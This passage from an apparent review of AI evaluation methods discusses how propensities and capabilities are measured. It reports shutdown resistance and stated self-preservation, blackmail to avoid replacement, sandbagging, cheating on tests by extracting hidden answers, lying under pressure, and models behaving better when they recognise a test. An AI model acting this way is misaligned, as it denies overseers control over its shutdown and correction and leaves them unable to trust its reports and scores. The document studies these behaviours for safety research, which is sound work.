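Another dispute in 2025 was about how to explain the rate at which models resisted shutdown in tests by Palisade Research. Palisade gave models a series of simple questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later questions. The original instructions asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't finished. Many readers took the resistance as a sign of self-preservation.

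Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting shutdown.

Other models behaved differently. Palisade tried increasingly firm instructions, ending with one that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. A later version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models varied widely, but they were consistently less likely to obey the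 shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, since developers usually train models to give the system prompt priority.

The evidence therefore supports Google DeepMind's explanation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior better than it supports extending that explanation to every model. It also doesn't establish a general drive for self-preservation, because a model might resist only because shutdown would interrupt its current task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

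Why an agent resists shutdown may matter less to an operator than to a theorist. If people give agents vague instructions in practice, an agent that resists shutdown under vague instructions is a problem whatever its reasons. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because clearer wording should help if the agent misread its priorities but will probably do little if it resists for some other reason.

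### Missing controls and loaded words

According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on scheming in 2025 as anecdotal and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. A control is a run that leaves out the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same. Anthropic's study did include controls for a scenario where the model could let an executive die. The researchers excluded any model that let him die in more than 1% of runs where it had no reason to do so.

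A control can still mislead if the tester adjusts the scenario first. Suppose a tester writes twenty versions of a scenario in which the firm threatens to replace the office agent, and the agent's true leak rate is 2% in all of them. She runs each version 50 times. The version with the most leaks will probably show three or more by chance, a rate of at least 6%. She keeps that version, removes the threat, runs it again and finds a rate of about 2%. The threat appears to have tripled the rate, although it had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis.

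Their study is in part an answer to the criticism. They registered their plan in advance and varied twelve features of the prompt and surroundings independently, in 11 environments with 23 models, for a total of 628,653 runs. When they adjusted the environments to produce more of the behaviour, they used random combinations of features and random models, so that the adjustments wouldn't favour the combination they expected to be worst. They then fitted this formula:

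p(behaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b reflects the model and the environment, and each c is the effect of one feature at its current setting. Adding to any c multiplies the odds of the behaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%, so the method treats those changes as equally large even though the second is far larger in percentage points.

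Stating a goal in the instructions and creating a conflict between the agent's goal and its users' goals were among the largest influences on the behaviour. Where either had a clear effect, it increased the behaviour 92% of the time. Instructions not to act against people's wishes and instructions on whether to act independently also had large effects. Whether the agent's action would achieve anything made little difference, although the cues about this were often subtle. This is some evidence that the models weren't weighing consequences closely. Irrelevant filler text raised the rate of the behaviour in Anthropic's models and lowered it in Meta's, so Anthropic's worry about prompts crowded with important facts may apply to only some model families.

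Järviniemi and colleagues also call what they measured "unsanctioned behaviour" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" implies that the model has different values from people. In one office scenario, some Claude models failed to send an email that a user had asked for, and this counted as unsanctioned. The researchers read the runs and found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. This could be quite sensible when a decision is contentious, a possibility that a label like "sabotage" would have hidden.

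This work answers much of the complaint about controls, but it does not show how far the results apply outside the tests. The researchers had adjusted all the environments to produce bad behaviour, and the Claude 4.5 models often said they suspected a test.

### Questionnaires and agents

Many propensity tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do, rather than placing it in a simulated office. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers do not reliably predict how an agent built on the same model will behave.

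In one of their examples, a model is told that it works at an AI company, that the company will retire it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent actually in that position might learn of its retirement from one line in a cheerful email about a new version, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out the chance to copy itself, so the agent would have to notice it and then make the copy over many steps, with new information arriving after each one. The two situations differ in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes the problem.

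A questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour accurately and report it honestly. Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The models answered "no" over 99% of the time, but used the tools in 10.5% to 79% of tasks under pressure. This is only indirect evidence about self-prediction, because the question was about what the models were allowed to do rather than what they would do.

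*Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* makes a similar argument against tests of models' concern for animals. One test asks whether a tourist in Thailand should choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. Almost all writing that compares the two comes from animal advocates, so a model can give the expected answer by continuing a familiar pattern, even if it would not consider animals when planning a whole trip. The article recommends measuring habits in specific, realistic settings, arguing that models probably don't have general values that a questionnaire could measure.

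Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question open. Their argument shows that questionnaire answers could diverge from an agent's behaviour, but the firm would have to test its own agent to find out whether they do. The argument also concerns what people infer from questionnaires, and a test made of short messages is a reasonable sample of a model's work if customers only ever ask it for advice in short messages.

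### Reporting a response curve

Voudouris and colleagues' account of dispositions addresses much of this. On their account, a propensity should change with the context, so it is a mistake to report one rate without its conditions. A developer could instead report a response curve showing how the rate varies with the goal, the threat, the tool names and other conditions. The 8%, 16% and 59% rates for o4-mini, each reported with its conditions, would be the first points on such a curve.

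Any such curve will have large gaps. The twelve features that Järviniemi and colleagues varied can combine in about 7.4 million ways in each environment, almost twelve times the number of runs they made across all models and environments. Their formula estimates the untested combinations by assuming that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are. Ruan and colleagues found that pressure adds little once the agent has a goal, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

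A curve of relative effects also can't show how large a risk is. Suppose a threat of replacement doubles the odds of a leak, which raises the rate from 20% to 33% in a test tuned to produce leaks. If the office agent's normal rate is 1 in 100,000, the same doubling raises it to 2 in 100,000. The test may have identified a real cause, but the firm still needs the normal rate to estimate the risk.

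A more serious problem is not knowing which part of the curve applies. A provider could perhaps survey its customers' tool names before release, but only if it has thought to ask about them. Whether an agent identifies its situation as a test is especially hard to vary. If this changes its behaviour and it recognises most tests, the tester learns very little about the curve beyond the agent's behaviour under test.

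A cautious provider might use the highest rate found in any plausible context, but it would then have to decide which contexts are plausible. Ruan and colleagues raised the scheming rate of the smaller of their two Qwen models to 99% by giving it a goal and a light hint. If the provider takes the highest rate across all possible prompts, it is measuring a capability rather than a propensity.

The same thing happens less obviously when a prompt gives the model a role. If the firm tells its agent to win the largest client's business at any cost and the agent leaks a contract to do so, the leak may mostly reflect the agent's readiness to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues classify such cases in two ways. In describing their method, they count runs with a stated goal as tests of capability, but in their results they count runs with a goal and no hint as tests of propensity. Both labels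 are understandable. The leak rate under such prompts is useful to a provider whose customers write them, if the provider combines it with an estimate of how often they do. It is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with ordinary instructions.

A tester can partly separate the role from the model by changing the assigned goal. If the agent obstructs its replacement when the goal favours staying but assists when it favours leaving, it is probably just pursuing whatever goal it has. If it obstructs in both cases, the role can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's study included a similar variation, in which the replacement would share the current model's objectives. According to VentureBeat, models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, which the assigned goal doesn't explain. Others wrote that they distrusted the replacement's real intentions,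 which would give even a model devoted to its assigned goal a reason to stay.

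## How propensities enter capability scores

According to Carro and colleagues, capability evaluations are meant to show what a system can and cannot do. But a system can fail a test for reasons other than inability. Suppose the firm gives its office agent 100 long contracts and asks it to find the termination clause in each. The agent gets 40 right. In 20 others it refuses because the contract is confidential, in 25 it reads the first few pages and guesses wrong, and in the last 15 it reads everything and still picks the wrong clause. Its score is 40%, but only the last 15 failures are good evidence that it can't do the task. If it were willing and made an effort, it might score up to 85%.

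Refusals are usually easy to spot in a transcript, but low effort is harder to recognise. An agent that stops after three pages may have no inclination to continue or may lose track of long documents, and the two can look the same. Low effort also doesn't require any intention to deceive. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who introduced herself that way would have underestimated what those models could do.

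### What elicitation does about refusal and low effort

The easiest remedy is a better prompt that tells the agent the firm owns the contracts and instructs it to read each one to the end before answering. This may fix both the refusals and the skimming, but if the score doesn't rise, the firm won't know whether the agent lacks the ability or the prompt wasn't good enough.

Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to comply with every request. This reduces refusals more thoroughly than prompting does. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer argues that such training mostly removes the kinds of underperformance that also appear during training. Aversion to harmful tasks is probably one of them, provided the training includes some harmful tasks. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, might survive if it is confined to a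 few important tests. Clymer also worries about models that imitate people and so do a task the way a person would, even when they could do it better another way.

The third method is to train the model further on the task, for example on contracts with the right clause marked. If skimming lowers the agent's score, training should discourage it, whatever its cause. This works only if the agent also skims the training contracts and the training signal distinguishes good answers from poor ones. Training may also teach the agent to find clauses that it couldn't find before, which prompting mostly doesn't do.

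If the agent finds 80 clauses after this work, the firm has to attribute at least some of the original failures to a tendency to refuse or skim rather than a lack of ability. Similarly, a single success at a dangerous task after elicitation shows that the model can do something it previously didn't do.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so with some "reasonable" prompt. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the prompt supplies much of the ability. They don't count abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, although they acknowledge that anyone who can fine-tune the model could exploit those. So whether a model has a capability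 can depend on whether the user is an ordinary customer or has a copy of the weights.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Judging how well elicitation works on an ordinary model is hard because nobody knows how much ability remains hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They trained each "password-locked" model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the better answers without the password.

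The score with the password gives a ceiling for comparison. If a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it, and an elicitation method raises the score without the password to 46%, the method has recovered 36 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 90% of the gap.

The experiments used programming problems, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On the tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. Training on one group of subjects usually restored performance in the others as well, even when the groups had different passwords.

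The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed its teacher but often remained well below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. A tester who trains a strong model on poor examples may therefore be partly measuring the quality of the examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of demonstrating them, often worked but was less reliable. It needs the model to produce some correct answers, and in mathematics the imitated model was so weak that it produced few.

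Later work has mostly confirmed that further training is effective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that prompting was unreliable but that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance, although it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models with a different method, about as much as fine-tuning does. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better after elicitation than it had when unlocked.)

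These recovery rates are impressive, but they come from models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform. Most of the locks in the 2024 experiments came from a fairly short round of training, which may be easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models that they locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. But an ordinary model's underperformance might depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present, and testers have no comparable ceiling for checking how much capability they have recovered.

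### Revealing an ability or creating one

A password-locked model had the ability before the tester trained it. With ordinary models this is often unclear. Greenblatt and colleagues say that if a model stops showing an ability after safety training, fine-tuning might either bring out the hidden ability or teach it again. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who compares only the scores before training may not be able to tell an ability the model has but doesn't show from one it lacks.

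They suggest measuring how much the model has to learn from the training data. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's error on the first training example just before it learns from that example, ℓ₂ is its error on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average error on new examples. Errors are measured in bits, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of one half has an error of 1 bit, and a model that is certain of the right answer has an error of 0. The sum is roughly the amount of useful information the model has absorbed.

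Suppose the agent must say whether each contract allows early termination. It starts by guessing, with an error of 1 bit, and after training it gives the right answer a probability of about 93%, with an error of 0.1 bits. The EDL is 0.9 bits if a single example produced the whole improvement, and about 450 bits if the improvement came steadily over 1,000 examples. The agent's scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but in the first case it probably already knew how to read the clause and only needed to find out what the firm wanted.

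*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several model families and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how many parameters training can change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't hold much new knowledge, so much of the gain probably came from abilities the models already had.

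Learning a skill from a small amount of information doesn't prove that the model already had it, though. Some skills are so simple that a model can learn them from scratch in a few examples. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to change its behaviour when a particular year appears in the prompt. A tester who trained it to do that would be wrong to conclude that it had a hidden capability.

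Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line according to what the model could practically produce before the training. Training that makes such behaviour more common is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They analyse a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability q of an answer y is proportional to

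q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁴, or about 55. An agent that originally found the right clause 2% of the time would find it about 53% of the time. That looks like a new skill, but the training has only made an occasional success common. If the original probability was one in a billion, the same training would raise it to about one in 18 million, which is still useless. In practice it probably wouldn't even do that, because the agent would never produce a correct answer for the training to reward.

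A language model assigns nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so "could produce" needs a practical limit. Li and Liu make that limit depend on the original model, how the tester samples its answers, how she recognises a good one, and how much computing power she can use. The boundary between revealing an ability and creating one therefore varies with these conditions.

Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, while teaching it a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier. A provider could therefore report how much data, money and expertise it took to produce the dangerous behaviour. For risk analysis, that would probably be more useful than a verdict on whether the model already had the capability.

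### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open models

The cost of further training matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model, and its refusals stop only people who don't. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this ignores what determined attackers could do to the model after its release.

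They therefore acted as a well-funded attacker might. They trained one internal version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these with existing open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas.

The retrained versions did worse than o3 overall. In biology they matched or slightly exceeded the best existing open models, which OpenAI had not retrained in the same way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either area even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

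On one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. That zero would have been badly wrong as a measure of capability. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology after retraining partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks, further training made little difference. We would expect this pattern if refusals had hidden much of the model's ability in biology and none in cybersecurity, though the two areas also differ in other ways.

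The difference in score between the released model and the version trained only to stop refusing is mostly due to propensity, and any further gain from specialised training is due to ability, whether hidden or new. But even the highest score is only an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their scaffolding simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Their comparison with other open models, however, probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have, since those models might also have improved with retraining.

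### When a model cheats on the test

A propensity can also make a model look more capable than it is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

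| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

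Suppose a model tries ten long tasks. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, a change of this size on the longest tasks can alter it substantially.

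Each treatment makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh, since a model can cheat on a task that it is able to do. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but a model may well cheat more often when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. As of January, only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

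METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a tester could change the capability estimate by rewriting a sentence about the rules, without making the task any easier.

Which treatment makes sense depends on the risk. If the firm wants to know whether its agent could replace a programmer, a program that passes the test only because the agent found the answer key is worthless. But finding a hidden answer key is a relevant skill when an analyst wants to know whether a model could get around security controls, and counting it as a failure would discard evidence of that ability. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly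 beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is reasonable, but it means the conclusion rested mainly on evidence from outside METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Capability as an upper bound on risk

Clymer writes that capabilities suggest skills as opposed to propensities, but adds, "I don't know how to precisely distinguish these". Because of such problems, he proposes a practical definition instead, in which a capability is a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment.

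For the office agent, the measure could be the number of confidential emails it sends to the wrong client in a month. The firm would build a mock office where a leak harms nobody, try to make the agent leak as often as possible, and use the result to estimate a ceiling for the real office. The earlier split of a leak into an attempt and a success shows why this can work:

p(leak) = p(attempt) × p(leak | attempt) ≤ p(leak | attempt)

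Even if an agent attempted a leak in every task, its leak rate couldn't be higher than its success rate when it tries. If the agent succeeds in one of 10,000 attempts after thorough elicitation and handles 10,000 tasks a month, the firm should expect at most one leak a month. The firm can calculate this limit without knowing how often the agent is inclined to leak, or whether an earlier failure was due to inability or reluctance. This is a considerable advantage because propensities are hard to measure.

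The ceiling holds only if the elicited agent does at least as well in the test as the real one would in the office. Clymer separates two versions of this requirement. When the danger comes from people misusing the model, the developer needs a test team at least as skilled and well equipped as the likely attackers, and it can judge this fairly directly. When the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, there are no human attackers to compare the team with, and the developer has to show that the model isn't holding anything back. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make much the same distinction in *Declare and Justify*. They think developers may be able to justify the assumption of adequate elicitation for misuse, but find it unclear how anyone could justify it for models acting autonomously. They want regulators to require developers to state such assumptions openly and defend them.

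The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Human demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do by its own methods. Clymer mentions a benchmark in which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training them to work like people might have held them back. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, one of the test tasks may have nothing in common with the training tasks. The mock office may lack some opportunity that exists in the real one. The ceiling applies to a fixed model in a fixed setting, and Clymer recommends repeating the evaluation as methods and conditions change.

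Even a valid ceiling may be too high to be useful. In the earlier table of invented probabilities, the agent leaks in 8 of 10 tasks when its instructions tell it to, and in about 8 of 100,000 in normal use. For 10,000 tasks a month, the ceiling is 8,000 leaks, while the expected number is about 0.8. The ceiling is 10,000 times as high because it is calculated as if the agent always tried to leak. A low ceiling can show that a weak agent is safe, but a capable agent's ceiling is high, so its safety depends on something else, such as its propensities or the safeguards around it, which the firm still has to estimate.

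The definition therefore includes propensity in capability. It limits the harm the model will cause in a particular deployment, which depends on skill, inclination and affordances together. If the firm disconnects the mail tool, the agent's "capability" to leak by email falls to zero. Sharkey and colleagues would call this a change in contextual capability only.

Propensity also enters through the argument for the ceiling. Clymer says that a developer who only prompts a helpful-only model, without training it on the dangerous task, has to argue that targeted sandbagging is unlikely, which is a claim about what the model tends to do. When he wrote the post, he thought that models weren't yet capable enough for targeted sandbagging, so one capability estimate supported the propensity claim, which supported another capability estimate. That argument is weaker for newer models. METR observed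 "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did not accuse the model of underperforming on purpose.

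## How capability enters measures of propensity

Suppose the firm checks its office agent's honesty by asking it 1,000 questions about old contracts and counting the true answers. The agent knows 600 of the answers and lies on one in ten of those, so it gives 540 true answers. The firm then installs a more capable model, which knows 900 of the answers and also lies on one in ten, so it gives 810 true answers. The score has risen from 54% to 81%, although the agent's propensity to lie hasn't changed.

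This test depends heavily on capability, because an agent can't reliably tell the truth without knowing it. Other propensity tests depend much less on capability. If the firm asks the agent to choose between two suppliers whose offers differ only in the owner's name, the choice takes hardly any skill, so a consistent preference for men's names would mostly reflect bias.

It can also be hard to predict whether greater capability will raise or lower a score. Suppose the firm counts the harmful emails its agent sends in a month. A more capable agent makes fewer careless mistakes and may be better at hiding harmful emails, both of which lower the count. But it also completes more of the harmful emails it attempts, which raises the count. The count could therefore go up or down even if the inclination to do harm stayed the same.

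### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this problem was among the safety benchmarks of the time. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical questions, into one capability score per model. It weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. The paper then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% when they are identical and 0% when they have no tendency to agree.

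Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations roughly as people would, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Unsurprisingly, people prefer the answers of more capable models. Ren and colleagues included both benchmarks because developers used them to measure alignment with human preferences, though some readers would not call either one a safety benchmark. They worried about "safetywashing", in which a company presents a gain in general ability as progress on safety.

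A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures ability. Companies that can afford the largest training runs can usually afford more safety training too, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured propensity perfectly. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either. Random scores would also produce a correlation near zero.

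The models in that study are long out of date. Its more lasting contribution was probably the recommendation to report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with general ability, since Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would have a low correlation.

### Separating lies from mistakes

An overlapping team later built a test of honesty intended to leave out knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. A false statement that the model believes is therefore not a lie.

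Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact. They then ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply. A program then compares the answer under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

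*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt. For example, some push the model to make up statistics, some ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and some check whether it stands by a falsehood it told earlier.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63.0%, with most of the other well-known models in between. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so the larger models knew more but also tended to lie more. A count of true answers would have mixed these two trends, which is good evidence that honesty and accuracy need separate measurements.

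Capability still affects the honesty score. If a model doesn't know the fact or answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the benchmark records no belief and therefore no lie. The score is the share of all examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model that knows less has fewer chances to lose points. Suppose one model has a belief in 50% of the examples and another in 90%, and each lies in 40% of the examples where it has a belief. The first lies in 20% of all examples and the second in 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64% even though they are equally inclined to lie.

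Some of the negative correlation with computing power may come from this. A tester could remove the effect by dividing the number of lies by the number of examples in which the model has a belief. She could also compare large and small models on just one of the six kinds of prompt, in which the instructions privately give every model the relevant facts. Larger models may also be better at following instructions, including instructions to mislead someone, which could contribute to the correlation.

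The method also assumes that the model's answers reflect its beliefs when it isn't under pressure. A model that gave the same false answer under pressure and in the neutral questions would appear honest but misinformed. The indirect questions make this harder, because the model would have to keep several answers consistent. That takes skill, so this weakness probably matters more for more capable models.

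### Recognising a test

Ren and colleagues avoided names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" in their prompts, because a model might take them as a sign that it was in a test and that its answer would deceive nobody. Noticing such clues takes ability, so evaluation awareness is partly a capability, and it can change the propensity that a tester observes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of bad behaviour will fall as it gets better at recognising tests, even if it behaves no better in real use.

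The size of the effect depends on three numbers:

measured rate = s × t + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, t is its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and u is its rate in the tests it takes to be real. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of cases when it said it was in a test and 55.1% when it said the situation was real. These rates can serve as t and u.

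Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If the blackmail rates for recognised and unrecognised tests stayed fixed, this rise would reduce the overall measured rate from about 54% to 45%. If the model recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 11%. These estimates are only illustrative because they combine results from different models.

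Measures of evaluation awareness also mix capability with propensity. A tester who counts how often a model mentions being in a test is measuring how often it recognises a test, multiplied by how often it mentions the tests it recognises. The count could rise because the model has become better at recognising tests or more likely to mention them. It could also fall while the model recognises as many tests as before, which would be worse because the tester would trust the results more than she should.

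The problem remains with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude 4.5 family, and a fixed benchmark becomes easier to recognise as models improve. Better results from successive models on the same benchmark are therefore fairly weak evidence that their propensities have improved, unless the tester has also checked how many of the models recognised it.

### A two-sided scale for propensities

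Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to measure propensities as rigorously as researchers already measure capabilities. For capabilities they start from a standard curve in the theory of exams:

p(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's level of capability and b is the difficulty of the question. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The number a sets how sharply success rises around that point. The curve is one-sided, in that more capability always means a better chance of success.

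With a propensity, it is possible to have too much as well as too little. In one of their examples, an agent can take $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very reckless agent would choose the third and a cautious one the first. On a scale of risk aversion where negative numbers mean seeking risk, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the "ideal band" for this question between −3 and 1. Their curve for propensities has a factor for each limit of the band:

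p(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

θ is now the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits. The first σ is small when the propensity is far below the band, and the second is small when it is far above. A and a′ are corrections that depend on r, half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)²

By construction, the model always succeeds if its propensity is exactly in the middle of the band and succeeds roughly half the time at either limit. In the choice between the three gambles, with *a* set to 1, an agent with a propensity of −1 always picks the best option. An agent at 0 picks it 90% of the time, one at 1 picks it 54% of the time, and one at 3 picks it 4% of the time.

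Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that the capability curve is a special case of this one. If no amount of the propensity is too much, u goes to infinity. The band then becomes infinitely wide, so 1/r approaches 0, e^(1/r) approaches 1, and a′ approaches a. Since a′r grows without limit, σ(a′r) approaches 1, and so does A. The factor for the upper limit also approaches 1, because any finite θ is far below u. The formula therefore reduces to σ(a(θ − l)), which is the capability curve with l as the difficulty.

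In this framework, a capability is mathematically like a propensity that a model can't have too much of. This similarity doesn't help much with the propensities that matter most in risk analysis. The firm wants its agent to have as little inclination to leak contracts as possible, so there is no lower limit. Removing the lower limit leaves σ(a(u − θ)), which is a capability curve in reverse. A tester therefore has to examine the questions themselves to work out whether they measure an inclination to leak or an inability to keep things confidential, because she can't tell from the shape of the curve.

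### Easy questions and graded prompts

The two-sided curve has no separate term for ability, so if a model gets a question wrong because it can't do the sum, the method counts the error as evidence about the model's propensity. To limit this problem, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made 1,412 deliberately easy multiple-choice questions covering four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

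One question offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The guaranteed $500 is clearly best, since the gamble pays about $387 on average. Neither a cautious nor a reckless agent should prefer the $400, so including it mainly lowers the score of a model that guesses. GPT-4.1 estimated the ideal band for each question from written guidelines.

The researchers then gave twelve models seven system prompts for each tendency, ranging from an absolute preference in one direction, through no preference, to an absolute preference in the other. For each model and prompt, they found the value of θ that made the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. If the method works, this estimate should rise with the preference level set in the prompt.

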